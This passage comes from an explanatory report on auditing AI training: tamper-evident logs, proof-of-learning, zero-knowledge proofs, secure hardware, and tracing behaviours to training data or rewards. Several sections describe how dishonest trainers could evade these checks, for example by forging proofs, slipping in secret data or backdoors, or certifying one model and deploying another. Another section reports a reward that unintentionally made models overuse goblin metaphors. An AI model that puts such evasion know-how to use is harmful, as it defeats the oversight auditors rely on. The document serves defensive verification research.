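Ojewale and colleagues therefore record three kinds of decision in the same log as technical events. An approval authorises, for example, a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A waiver allows a departure from the usual controls, with limits on its duration or scope. An attestation is a statement someone vouches for, such as that the developer has a licence for its data. Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, the versions covered, any conditions and the supporting documents.

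The design has three parts: capture, store and use. In the capture part, small programs attached to the training, release and monitoring tools write entries automatically, and people enter their decisions through a simple form. The store keeps the entries in order and links them so that later tampering is detectable. In the use part, auditors can check those links, filter the entries and compare versions.

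Every logged event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, the details, and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment. The events cover a model's whole life. Those before training record the sources and licences of the data and the approval to start. Later ones record test results, the configuration that went live, who can restore an earlier version, and how staff handled incidents.

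An invented log for a hospital that retrains a risk model might look like this:

| Time | Event | Responsible | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, 09:10 | Dataset registered | Data engineer | Version 7, adds a new laboratory test |
| 2 June, 11:00 | Training started | Training program | Starts from model 5, with code version and seed |
| 3 June, 14:20 | Evaluation | Test program | Model 6 passes all tests but one, which did not run |
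| 4 June, 10:05 | Waiver | Safety lead | Test on patients over 85 postponed for 30 days, too few cases |
| 4 June, 16:30 | Approval | Clinical committee | Model 6, for two wards only |
| 5 June, 07:00 | Deployment completed | Release program | Model 6, in all wards |

The last two entries conflict because the committee approved the model for two wards and the release program installed it everywhere. If the approval were in meeting minutes and the deployment in a software log, staff could easily miss the mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors could require an approval with the right scope before any deployment, and a program could check that rule.

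The paper also comes with an open-source library to show that the design is practical. Developers can attach it to a common training program with a few lines of code to record test results and settings such as the learning rate and seed. Those fields alone would not be enough to replay an update. For models in use, the library stores hashes of requests and responses (short codes computed from the text) and, at most, a brief preview. This protects privacy, but a hash can only confirm that a saved copy is genuine, not recover a lost one. A system that learns from its users, as Composer does, would need to keep the interactions themselves in a more restricted log.

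It is not yet clear how well such logs work in real organisations. Ojewale and colleagues leave that to future studies and acknowledge that a sequence of events does not prove that one caused another. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* notes that logs can grow to terabytes and reveal trade secrets, that keeping them can slow development, and that interpreting them takes time and expertise.

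### What developers actually log

In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied what programmers choose to record. They found 85 public projects that used software for privacy, fairness, explanation or security, and extracted 2,937 logging statements (lines of code that write to a log) from them. Two researchers then classified a sample of 340.

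Of these, 249 (73.2%) recorded no measurement or setting and mostly contained general debugging messages. Another 48 (14.1%) recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance and 15 recorded weights. The remaining 11 were unclear. Some projects calculated fairness measures but did not log them, including one that saved them in a separate spreadsheet file.

Foalem and colleagues then proposed a logging framework with measures for performance, fairness, explanation, privacy and security. To track fairness, for example, developers would log how results differ between demographic groups in both the training data and the model's predictions. The framework focuses on measurements and would complement a log of approvals and waivers.

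Of the 2,735 contributors invited to comment, 22 (0.8%) replied. All 22 agreed that logging a model's performance was essential for audits, and 21 agreed that logging its fairness was. When asked what they recorded themselves, 20 chose accuracy and similar measures, but none chose individual fairness, meaning whether a model treats similar people alike. The survey is weak evidence about developers in general because it drew so few replies and used questions that began "Do you agree". The code analysis is stronger evidence, although it counts each logging statement once, even if that statement writes thousands of entries.

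Many teams also use experiment trackers, which collect settings and measurements during a run and display them as charts. These tools are usually designed to prioritize finishing the run over keeping a complete record. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* explains that if the tracker fails, it will normally issue a warning and store data locally without stopping the training. This keeps researchers from losing weeks of work to a logging failure, but it can leave gaps that nobody notices until later. Each call to Trackio's logging function also advances its step counter by one, so a program that logs every ten updates should record the true update number too.

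Real records have gaps. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in training language models with 4-bit numbers. In one long run, the loss record is regular up to step 19,000, but only 74 exact values survive after that. The longest gap runs from step 24,710 to step 33,000, or 830 missing entries at one every ten steps. The researchers could not recover the seed for some experiments, but they mark what is missing, and their file format prevents an incomplete entry for an old run from silently taking a value from a newer one.

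X took a stricter approach, in which a program compares the model, data and code with recorded fingerprints before a run for publication and stops if anything has changed. A reasonable compromise would be to let the run continue if the charts fail, but keep the replay record separately and pause the run at the next checkpoint if any entries are missing.

### What open projects publish

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Marin, a community project, publish far more than most developers. Both release their training data and recipes along with the weights, according to Donaghy and colleagues. OLMo also documents its filtering and training settings in detail, as Ojewale and colleagues note. An outsider with enough computing power could use these recipes to train a similar model. But rounding differences would prevent the weights from matching exactly, and the outsider could not be sure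 whether a mismatch came from rounding or from an undisclosed change to the data.

Outsiders can still check other claims, such as reported test scores. Donaghy and colleagues downloaded an OLMo 2 checkpoint labeled with its training stage, step and number of tokens. They reran the tests and got the same scores as OLMo's developers wherever the test format was the same. A precise label and a fixed set of tests were enough for this check.

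OPEN-1B's developers also published a fingerprint of the model's state at every step and a tool for replaying any single step on ordinary hardware. Their checkpoints are mostly about half a billion tokens apart, compared with 40 billion for most of SwaFlow's. Based on the speed they report for eight GPUs, one GPU would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run.

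This openness slowed training, which is one reason OPEN-1B learned from only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what OLMo 2's smallest model received. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. The library that fixes the order of its arithmetic is proprietary. The published run covers only pretraining, so it has no episodes or graders to record.

Some developers share only charts of their training runs. In 2021 the model-sharing site Hugging Face began displaying training logs made with TensorBoard, a popular charting tool. A year later, up to 30% of new models came with such logs, but by July 2024 the share had fallen to 10%, according to Hugging Face's *Training metrics tab*. Some developers may have switched to other tools.

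In November 2026, Hugging Face started to let researchers stream training runs live, beginning with reinforcement learning experiments. O'Shei (2026), in *Live training streams bring public debugging to open RL*, welcomes the change because finished models are usually released with selected test scores and no record of failed attempts. The streams let viewers follow charts and intermediate checkpoints, but researchers choose which runs to show. To find out why rewards fell during a run, viewers would also need the episodes and the text that the graders saw.

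## How can anyone check that a training log is true?

Even viewers who received every episode from a live training stream would have to take the researchers' word that the records were accurate. A log can be inaccurate because someone altered it later or because it was false when written.

In the hospital log above, an employee could hide the mismatch by falsifying a true record, changing the committee's approval from "two wards" to "all wards". A log can also be false from the start, for example if the training program recorded version 7 of the dataset but loaded version 8. Cryptography can expose the employee's edit with little computation. The wrong version number is much harder to catch because nobody edited the log, so someone has to compare it with the training itself.

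### Making edits visible

SHA-256 is a common method for computing hashes, which are short codes derived from files. It produces a 32-byte hash whether a file holds one word or a whole model. Changing a single character gives a very different hash, and its designers aimed to make it impractical to find two files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If H is the hash function and + means joining two pieces of text, then:

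hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1 + entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2 + entry 3)

The approval is the fifth entry in the hospital's log. Editing it changes hash 5, which changes hash 6, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find that the stored hashes no longer match.

The employee could also recompute all the later hashes, which would make the false log consistent. To prevent this, the hospital can publish the latest hash, known as the log head, every evening or send it to a regulator. The rewritten log would then end in a different head from the published one. Entries written since the last publication aren't protected in this way, so if the hospital publishes daily, the employee has up to a day to rewrite them. The people who receive the heads should also compare them, because a dishonest hospital could keep two versions of the log and send out a different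 head for each.

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute everything after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining the hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, A to D:

AB = H(H(A) + H(B))

CD = H(H(C) + H(D))

root = H(AB + CD)

The hospital publishes the root. To prove that C is in the log, it gives the auditor C, H(D) and AB. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get CD, combines AB with CD, and checks that the answer equals the published root. The auditor never sees the other three entries.

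Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses the same kind of tree to store hashes of model checkpoints, and the tree takes up only kilobytes.

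Ojewale and colleagues want to extend this protection across organisations by linking the hospital's log to that of the company that supplied the model. Neither could then change its own part of the history undetected.

### Signing models

A hash shows that a file has not changed, but not who produced it. For that, the supplier needs a digital signature. The supplier publishes a public key, keeps the matching private key secret, and uses the private key to sign the hash of each model it releases. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed those exact weights. The hospital's software could refuse to load a model without a valid signature, which would stop someone from swapping in another model during delivery.

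The supplier can also sign a statement of what produced the model. The statement lists the hashes of the model, dataset, code and starting checkpoint, and names the service that ran the training. It is more convincing if the training service creates and signs it automatically, because a researcher then can't enter the wrong dataset. A dishonest supplier or someone who stole the private key could still sign a false statement, but the signature would at least identify who is accountable for it.

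### Replaying part of the run

To find out whether a log was true when written, a checker can repeat some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed this idea mainly so that owners could prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. For every step, the trainer also records which examples the program used, a hash of those examples and the settings. The verifier then does the following:

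1. Check that the starting weights look random, or ask for a similar proof for the earlier model they came from.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of saved checkpoints.
3. In each pass through the dataset, choose the few intervals with the largest movements and train through them again.
4. Accept the proof if each result is close enough to the checkpoint that the trainer saved.

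The verifier picks the largest movements because honest training tends to take small steps, while a forger who wants to save work has to take larger ones.

The verifier has to accept a result that is "close enough" because different hardware rounds differently. The tolerance must be larger than these rounding differences but much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small image classifier. On a scale where 1 is the distance between independent models, repeating one step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of about 0.96, almost as large as the distance to an unrelated model. The verifier therefore checks short intervals.

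The tolerance also gives a dishonest trainer some room. Srivastava and colleagues point out that later papers showed how people could forge such proofs.

In Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the aim is to check which data the model learned from. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints. The main test uses the fact that a language model briefly remembers the text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W:

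memorisation = average loss on unused text − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on unused text is 3.00 at two consecutive checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 2.99 to 2.90. Memorisation rises from 0.01 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on d between the two checkpoints. If a trainer claims to have used some data and the checkpoints show no such rise, the verifier can retrain that part of the run to find out more. In the experiments, testing 1% of the data was enough to reveal when a trainer had skipped even a small part of the data it declared.

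Choi and colleagues also make it harder to invent a dataset after training. The trainer must compute the random seed from a hash of the data, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later changes one character in the dataset, the required order changes completely and the checkpoints no longer match it.

Secret additions are harder to detect. In one experiment, researchers added 50% more text from the same source to one part of the run, and the memorisation test did not detect it, because a verifier cannot test text it does not know about. Retraining that part did reveal the addition. A trainer who added a modest amount of data in only a few places would probably escape detection, so the method cannot rule out a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The method can cover retraining on successive batches of new data,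 with a new seed for each, but not reinforcement learning or continuous learning during use, where nobody knows the data in advance.

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. The trainer and an auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after each layer of the network. Rounding usually erases the differences between their machines. But if the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 on one and 3 on the other. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding whenever a result is close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this log, three types of GPU produced identical weights.

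Disputes are easy to settle when rerunning the same training produces identical weights. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints and compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint that doesn't match, which takes about 10 comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then only has to rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

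The rounding log used about 20 MB per step for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The auditor needed at most about 25 of the logged decisions per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones. The auditor also has to repeat the entire run, so this method is better suited to a client who already suspects a problem than to routine checks.

### Newer spot checks

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to tolerances but applied them to gradients. They argue that later steps in an update, such as limiting the size of the gradient, can shrink a suspicious difference before it reaches the weights. They compare the whole spread of differences, since a single average distance can hide a large change to a few weights. They set the tolerance by running the same honest training on different kinds of GPU.

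The company training the model must publish hashes of its records before a random draw determines which training intervals an audit committee will replay. If the company knew the selection in advance, it could run those intervals honestly and cheat on the rest. It also puts down a deposit, which it loses if it fails the audit.

The check caught every attack that Su and colleagues tried, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. That attack beat proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. The system wrongly rejected honest work at most 1.1% of the time. It is designed to catch only deviations that visibly change the gradients, and it does not cover direct attacks on the optimizer's state.

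*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines spot checks with a signed hash chain. Each entry in the chain covers one update and contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The "after" fingerprints of one entry must match the "before" fingerprints of the next, so a trainer cannot easily slip an extra update between them. For the spot checks, the system replays a random 1% of the updates during training.

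If n updates are false, the chance that the replays catch at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% for a single false update, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. In the experiments, the system was almost certain to detect secret additions large enough to poison a model. But the researchers spread those additions evenly over the run. The same amount of text packed into a few updates would be much more likely to go undetected, unless the system replayed a larger share of the updates.

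The trainer also owns the computer that runs the replays. Liu and Sharma put the signing and checking in a deliberately scrambled program, and assume that the trainer cannot alter, copy or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for their public leaderboard of academic training runs, but it is a strong one for a large laboratory with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat.

### Proving a step without revealing it

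Most of these methods require the trainer to show somebody its data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer prove that a calculation is correct while keeping its inputs secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for neural networks. The trainer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the hidden data and weights later. It then rewrites the training step as a list of equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them.

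The verifier checks the trainer's claim at random points. For example, suppose the true answer is a straight line and the trainer claims a different one. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks one of a billion points at random and compares the lines there, the false line has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Real proofs use more complicated curves and a series of questions. With one common technique, the verifier can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds.

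Producing the proof is slow because it has to account for every intermediate number. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the proving program used 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. It fit on one GPU only because it processed the layers one at a time. Most of these systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one GPUs normally perform in training.

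Proving that training was done correctly has become faster since the first systems. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what its developers called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Kaizen (2024) could summarise many steps in one small proof, but needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million weights, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended proofs to large language models by proving changes only to a small adapter while the other weights stay fixed. In its slowest case, a step with a single training example took 249 seconds to prove and under four seconds to verify. At that rate, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples would need about 29 days of proving on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that took 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs in Xia and colleagues' comparison.

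Ordinary statistical models have their own versions. For example, *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove each step by proving only how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer cannot tune the model to those questions. The trainer then proves the model's score. Proving the main parts of the calculation took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training had lasted. Such a proof could confirm the evaluation entry in the hospital's log but not the dataset entry, because another dataset might have led to the same score.

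ZkAudit, a different design, covers both. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, ZkAudit first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data or model and receive answers with proofs. The training method usually remains public, though. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the verifier's program has to contain the method, which is awkward for companies that treat it as a trade secret.

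### Secure chips and outside witnesses

Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called a hardware attestation, shows that a genuine chip loaded that exact program, but someone has to read the program to find out what it does. The attestation doesn't cover the dataset unless the program also hashes the data it reads and reports the hash.

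Secure chips run ordinary training code, so they avoid most of the computation a zero-knowledge proof requires, and only the hardware limits model size. Training loses some speed, and users have to trust the manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Su and colleagues cite recent work in which AI programs on trusted hardware remained exposed to weaknesses in the processor or the computer around it.

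Rival governments might not accept a guarantee from one country's chip companies. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. They also point out that in any scheme where all the records come from the trainer, the trainer could invent a consistent set of records for training that never happened.

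One proposed solution is to have an outside auditor monitor the training. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the model. During training, an auditor-owned device on the cables between machines hashes the messages that pass. If the training is deterministic, replaying any step should produce exactly the same messages. The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof for randomly chosen parts of the calculation, using the arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed.

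Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly to make the calculations deterministic. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system yet, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, both increasingly important at the frontier. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes similar devices on the network, but would have inspectors rerun samples of the work in an isolated facility and would wait for zero-knowledge proofs to improve before using them.

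The table compares the methods that researchers have tested on real training.

| Source | What a successful check supports | Who or what people must trust | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The replayed steps lead from one checkpoint to the next | A verifier with access to the weights and data | 23 million weights | Stored checkpoints and the replayed steps |
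| Choi and colleagues | The model trained on most of the declared data | A verifier with access to the weights and data | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any replays |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The whole run matches the declared procedure | At least one honest auditor with access to the weights and data | 117 million weights | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus a full repeat by the auditor |
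| Su and colleagues | Gradients in the replayed intervals look honest | A majority of the audit committee | A Qwen3 language model | 14.3% more computation |
| Liu and Sharma | The updates form an unbroken chain and the replayed ones are correct | The scrambled program on the trainer's computer | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step is correct | The cryptography and the software that implements it | 13 billion weights, nearly all fixed | About 1,000 times the computation time of the step |

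Random replays already look affordable for a company that fine-tunes a modest model, but it is less clear that they are for frontier training. Liu and Sharma measured their system on two GPUs, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1, the 405-billion-weight model behind the estimates above, on 16,384.

### What a true log can leave out

A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is in the log, but not that every event was logged. Within a single run, the chain of weights helps reveal missing updates, because each would leave a gap between one fingerprint and the next. Leaving out failed tests, abandoned runs or discarded examples creates no such gap. An auditor could have replayed every Composer update without learning about the discarded broken tool calls.

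Developers could make omissions easier to notice by logging each run and each test before it starts. An entry with no result would then need an explanation. This would still rely on developers to log everything, but they would decide whether to log a run or test before knowing if its result was flattering.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because a replay from saved episodes and rewards can show only that they lead to the new weights. Confirming that the model produced those episodes and that the grader gave those rewards requires separate checks.

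Proof of one training run doesn't rule out another, so a developer could have one model certified and offer its customers a different one. Proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer could address this, and they are improving quickly. An early system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens of text. Xia and colleagues also list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second on a 31-billion-weight model, using one GPU.

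A secret training run whose model never reaches customers would need a different kind of check. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes ways to verify that a data centre is not training a frontier model, without revealing what else it is doing. According to the paper, answering users' requests naturally has a property that frontier training cannot have, and the approach relies on this difference. Inspectors would still need to know that the data centre existed.

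Finally, a training run can be a bad idea even if its log is accurate. The lender in the earlier example could prove that it had trained on exactly the data it declared and still turn away self-employed applicants who would have repaid.

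## Can a behaviour be traced to the data or reward that caused it?

Even with a perfect list of the loans the lender's model learned from, an auditor would not know which of them led the model to reject a particular applicant. The list gives the model's lineage, which covers every training example, including many that had no effect on the rejection and some that made it less likely.

Research on attribution usually counts an example as a cause if the model would have behaved differently without it. The direct test is to remove the example, retrain with the same seed and compare the two models. The lender would need a million retrainings to test every loan this way. Even occasional checks can take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining. Removing one example at a time can also miss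 a cause. If fifty near-identical loans led the model to rate self-employed applicants as riskier, removing any one of them might change almost nothing.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this older statistical method to modern machine learning. They start by asking how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

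influence = −(test gradient) · H⁻¹ (training gradient)

The training gradient shows how the loss on the training example depends on each weight, and therefore which way the example pulls the weights. The Hessian, H, is a table of how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes. Where these values are large, the rest of the data constrain the weights tightly, so one example can move them only a little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull into a movement of the weights. Multiplying by the test gradient then gives the resulting change in the test loss. The investigator multiplies this result by −1/n to estimate the effect of removing the example from a dataset of n examples.

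Suppose a model has one weight, predicts that number for everyone, and trains on the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 with squared-error loss. Training sets the weight to the average, 3. At that weight, the loss on the value 6 has a gradient of 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and the Hessian is 2. According to the formula, removing the 6 would change the weight by ¼ × (−6 ÷ 2) = −0.75, to 2.25. The true average of the other three values is 2, so the estimated change is in the right direction but a quarter too small. With a thousand examples, it would be only about 0.1% too small.

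Influence functions are much harder to apply to neural networks. The Hessian of a model with 16 billion weights has 256 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a clear low point of the loss, which large models seldom reach. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied an approximation to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The researchers checked their estimates against another approximation, not against retrained models. They also found that patterns of influence varied significantly with model size, so results from a small model may not apply to a larger one.

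### Adding up the training steps

A simpler method follows the training itself. Each time the program trains on an example, the loss on a test example changes slightly, and the sum of those changes is the example's total effect. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, called this method TracIn and estimated the sum from saved checkpoints:

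influence ≈ sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (training gradient · test gradient)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that training on the example also reduces the test loss when the dot product is positive, and increases it when the dot product is negative.

For example, in a model with two weights and a learning rate of 0.1, suppose the training gradient at the first checkpoint is (1, 2) and the test gradient is (3, −1). Their dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so the training example lowered the test loss by about 0.1. At the second checkpoint the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Their dot product is −2, so the training example raised the test loss by about 0.2. The total is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the training example made the model worse on the test example overall.

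That harm can be welcome, depending on the test example. If the example is a transcript of a chatbot insulting a user, a higher loss means the model has become less likely to produce the insult. An investigator tracing the insults to their source would look for training examples with large positive scores.

The score also depends on which checkpoints are used. With only the first checkpoint above, the example would have seemed to help. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, and a few unusual examples with very large gradients can get inflated scores. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes, whereas optimizers like AdamW rescale every step.

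Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, calculated the products at every step while the model trained, so they didn't have to choose checkpoints. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The rule averages how much each member adds when joining every possible group of the others. For a single small training step, the result is almost the same as TracIn's formula, with the sign reversed. Training already computes most of the numbers the method needs, so the smallest version of GPT-2 trained at nearly its normal speed. A more precise version, which divides credit among near-copies, roughly doubled the training time.

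Under the more precise version, about 16% of the training text was scored as harmful, even though its publishers had already cleaned it several times. When Wang and colleagues removed this text and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the scores can identify bad data in bulk, but weaker evidence that any particular passage did harm. The method also needs the test examples before training starts, so it can't directly trace an unexpected behaviour discovered after release. It was designed for plain gradient descent, but *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, which is more commonly used.

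### Predictions tested by retraining

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested attribution more directly by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the actual losses with those its method predicted. On a scale where 1 means the predictions ranked the retrained models perfectly, the method scored 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. The better of two earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier, and neither did better than guessing on Gemma.

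MAGIC computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through the run. Starting from the final model, it reloads each earlier state and calculates how slightly changing each example's importance at that step would have affected the result. This requires the saved states, data order and deterministic training described earlier. Its result applies to one specific model, whereas many older methods estimate how newly trained models would behave on average. For the heart patient whose estimated risk fell from 12% to 7%, an average over many possible June models could not explain the estimate from the model the hospital installed.

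The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Tracing one output takes three to five times as much computation as the original training, so tracing 100 outputs would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. That is practical for the image classifier, which took 15 minutes per output on one GPU, but not for a frontier model. The predictions also became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data instead of 1%. Some training set-ups respond so erratically to small changes in the data that developers have to modify them before the method works. In the Gemma test, the method traced behaviour only to the fine-tuning data, because pretraining had already finished.

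Methods that need less computation can still suggest which training examples to investigate. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how single training examples shift a model's internal features. One example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. As expected, it made the model more likely to refuse requests for violent scenes, but it also seemed to make informative answers less likely in general. The paper treats such findings as hypotheses to test by retraining, which seems the right use for them.

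### Finding text that matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the trillions of tokens used to train a language model for passages that match the model's output word for word. The search is fast and useful for finding the source of a quotation, but a match does not show that the passage caused the output. The same sentence may appear in hundreds of documents, and the model might have written it even if none of them had been in its training data.

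Text can also influence a model without matching its output. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the training data included a Wikipedia passage about a musician, and the test text was a new story about a violinist who takes up jazz. Out of about 320,000 training passages, the Wikipedia passage ranked around 146th by estimated influence on that kind of text but only about 20,917th by shared words. Trivial edits can also hide a source from tools that match text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code broke up the matches OLMoTrace relies on, and that OLMoTrace did badly on snippets longer than about 15 tokens.

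### Tracing a behaviour to a reward

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often. No test score or training chart pointed to a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward had unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, apparently because later training included some of the rewarded text. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the reward.

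The comparison between personalities is strong circumstantial evidence. A firmer test would train the same model twice, with and without the suspect reward. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) reports a similar test on a small driving program in a simulator. The program keeps a table of values, one for each action in each situation, so the researchers could replay its training log exactly. They replayed the final part of its training in three ways: with everything included, without the bad experiences (such as leaving the road), and with those experiences but without their penalties. The version trained with everything included reached its destination from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the other two failed from all 40.

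They could also trace single decisions. At one point the program braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, accelerating straight from the same situation had taken it off the road. The table shows how much the value of braking and steering left exceeded that of accelerating straight in each replay.

| Replay | Lead of braking left |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 6.14 |
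| The episode 435 experience without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Without that experience at all | −1.49 |

The penalty accounted for 5.66 points of the lead, and the rest of the experience, including the early end of the episode, accounted for 1.97. In 46 of 47 decisions, removing a few bad experiences or their penalties made the program choose the failed version's action, and for 25 decisions a single experience was enough. One limitation is that the replays use a fixed log, while a program trained without penalties would have tried different actions and had different experiences.

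This precision is possible because each entry in the table can change separately, whereas every update to a neural network changes weights that affect many behaviours. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a language model with 1.5 billion weights by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal first used a few examples to teach the model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then gave a bonus reward to some episodes containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps.

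In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal removed the boosted episodes and retrained. The frequency of the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different seeds. Removing the same number of other episodes had no effect, so the boosted episodes were a cause.

The attribution methods found the training steps where the model learned something, rather than the episodes that taught it this behaviour. When Nautiyal used them to pick out the boosted episodes, about 38% to 42% of their choices were correct, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size, without any reference to "QZXBT", worked about as well. In this kind of training, a group of responses produces an update only if their rewards differ, and the bonus made them differ. The methods' scores also used the same gradient for every episode in a step, so they could not have separated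 episodes within a step.

Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each response, but the results changed from seed to seed and even between two batches of responses from the same checkpoint. The logs held only hashes of the original episodes, so this test had to use newly generated responses. For all three seeds, however, the gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens themselves pointed in the expected direction. Attribution may work better on individual tokens than on whole responses, where the other tokens can easily obscure the effect of a few informative ones.

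Attribution can also be useful in reinforcement learning even when it doesn't reliably identify causes. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses influence scores to discard episodes that seem likely to harm training, including those that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. A developer can judge such a filter by whether the model improves, but blaming a particular episode for a particular behaviour requires stronger evidence, preferably from retraining the model without that episode.

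### Comparing checkpoints

Attribution usually starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed. People can discover what an update changed by comparing the checkpoints before and after it, most simply by giving both the same prompts and comparing their answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token. These probabilities can reveal a change even when the answers look the same, and even on text unrelated to the new behaviour.

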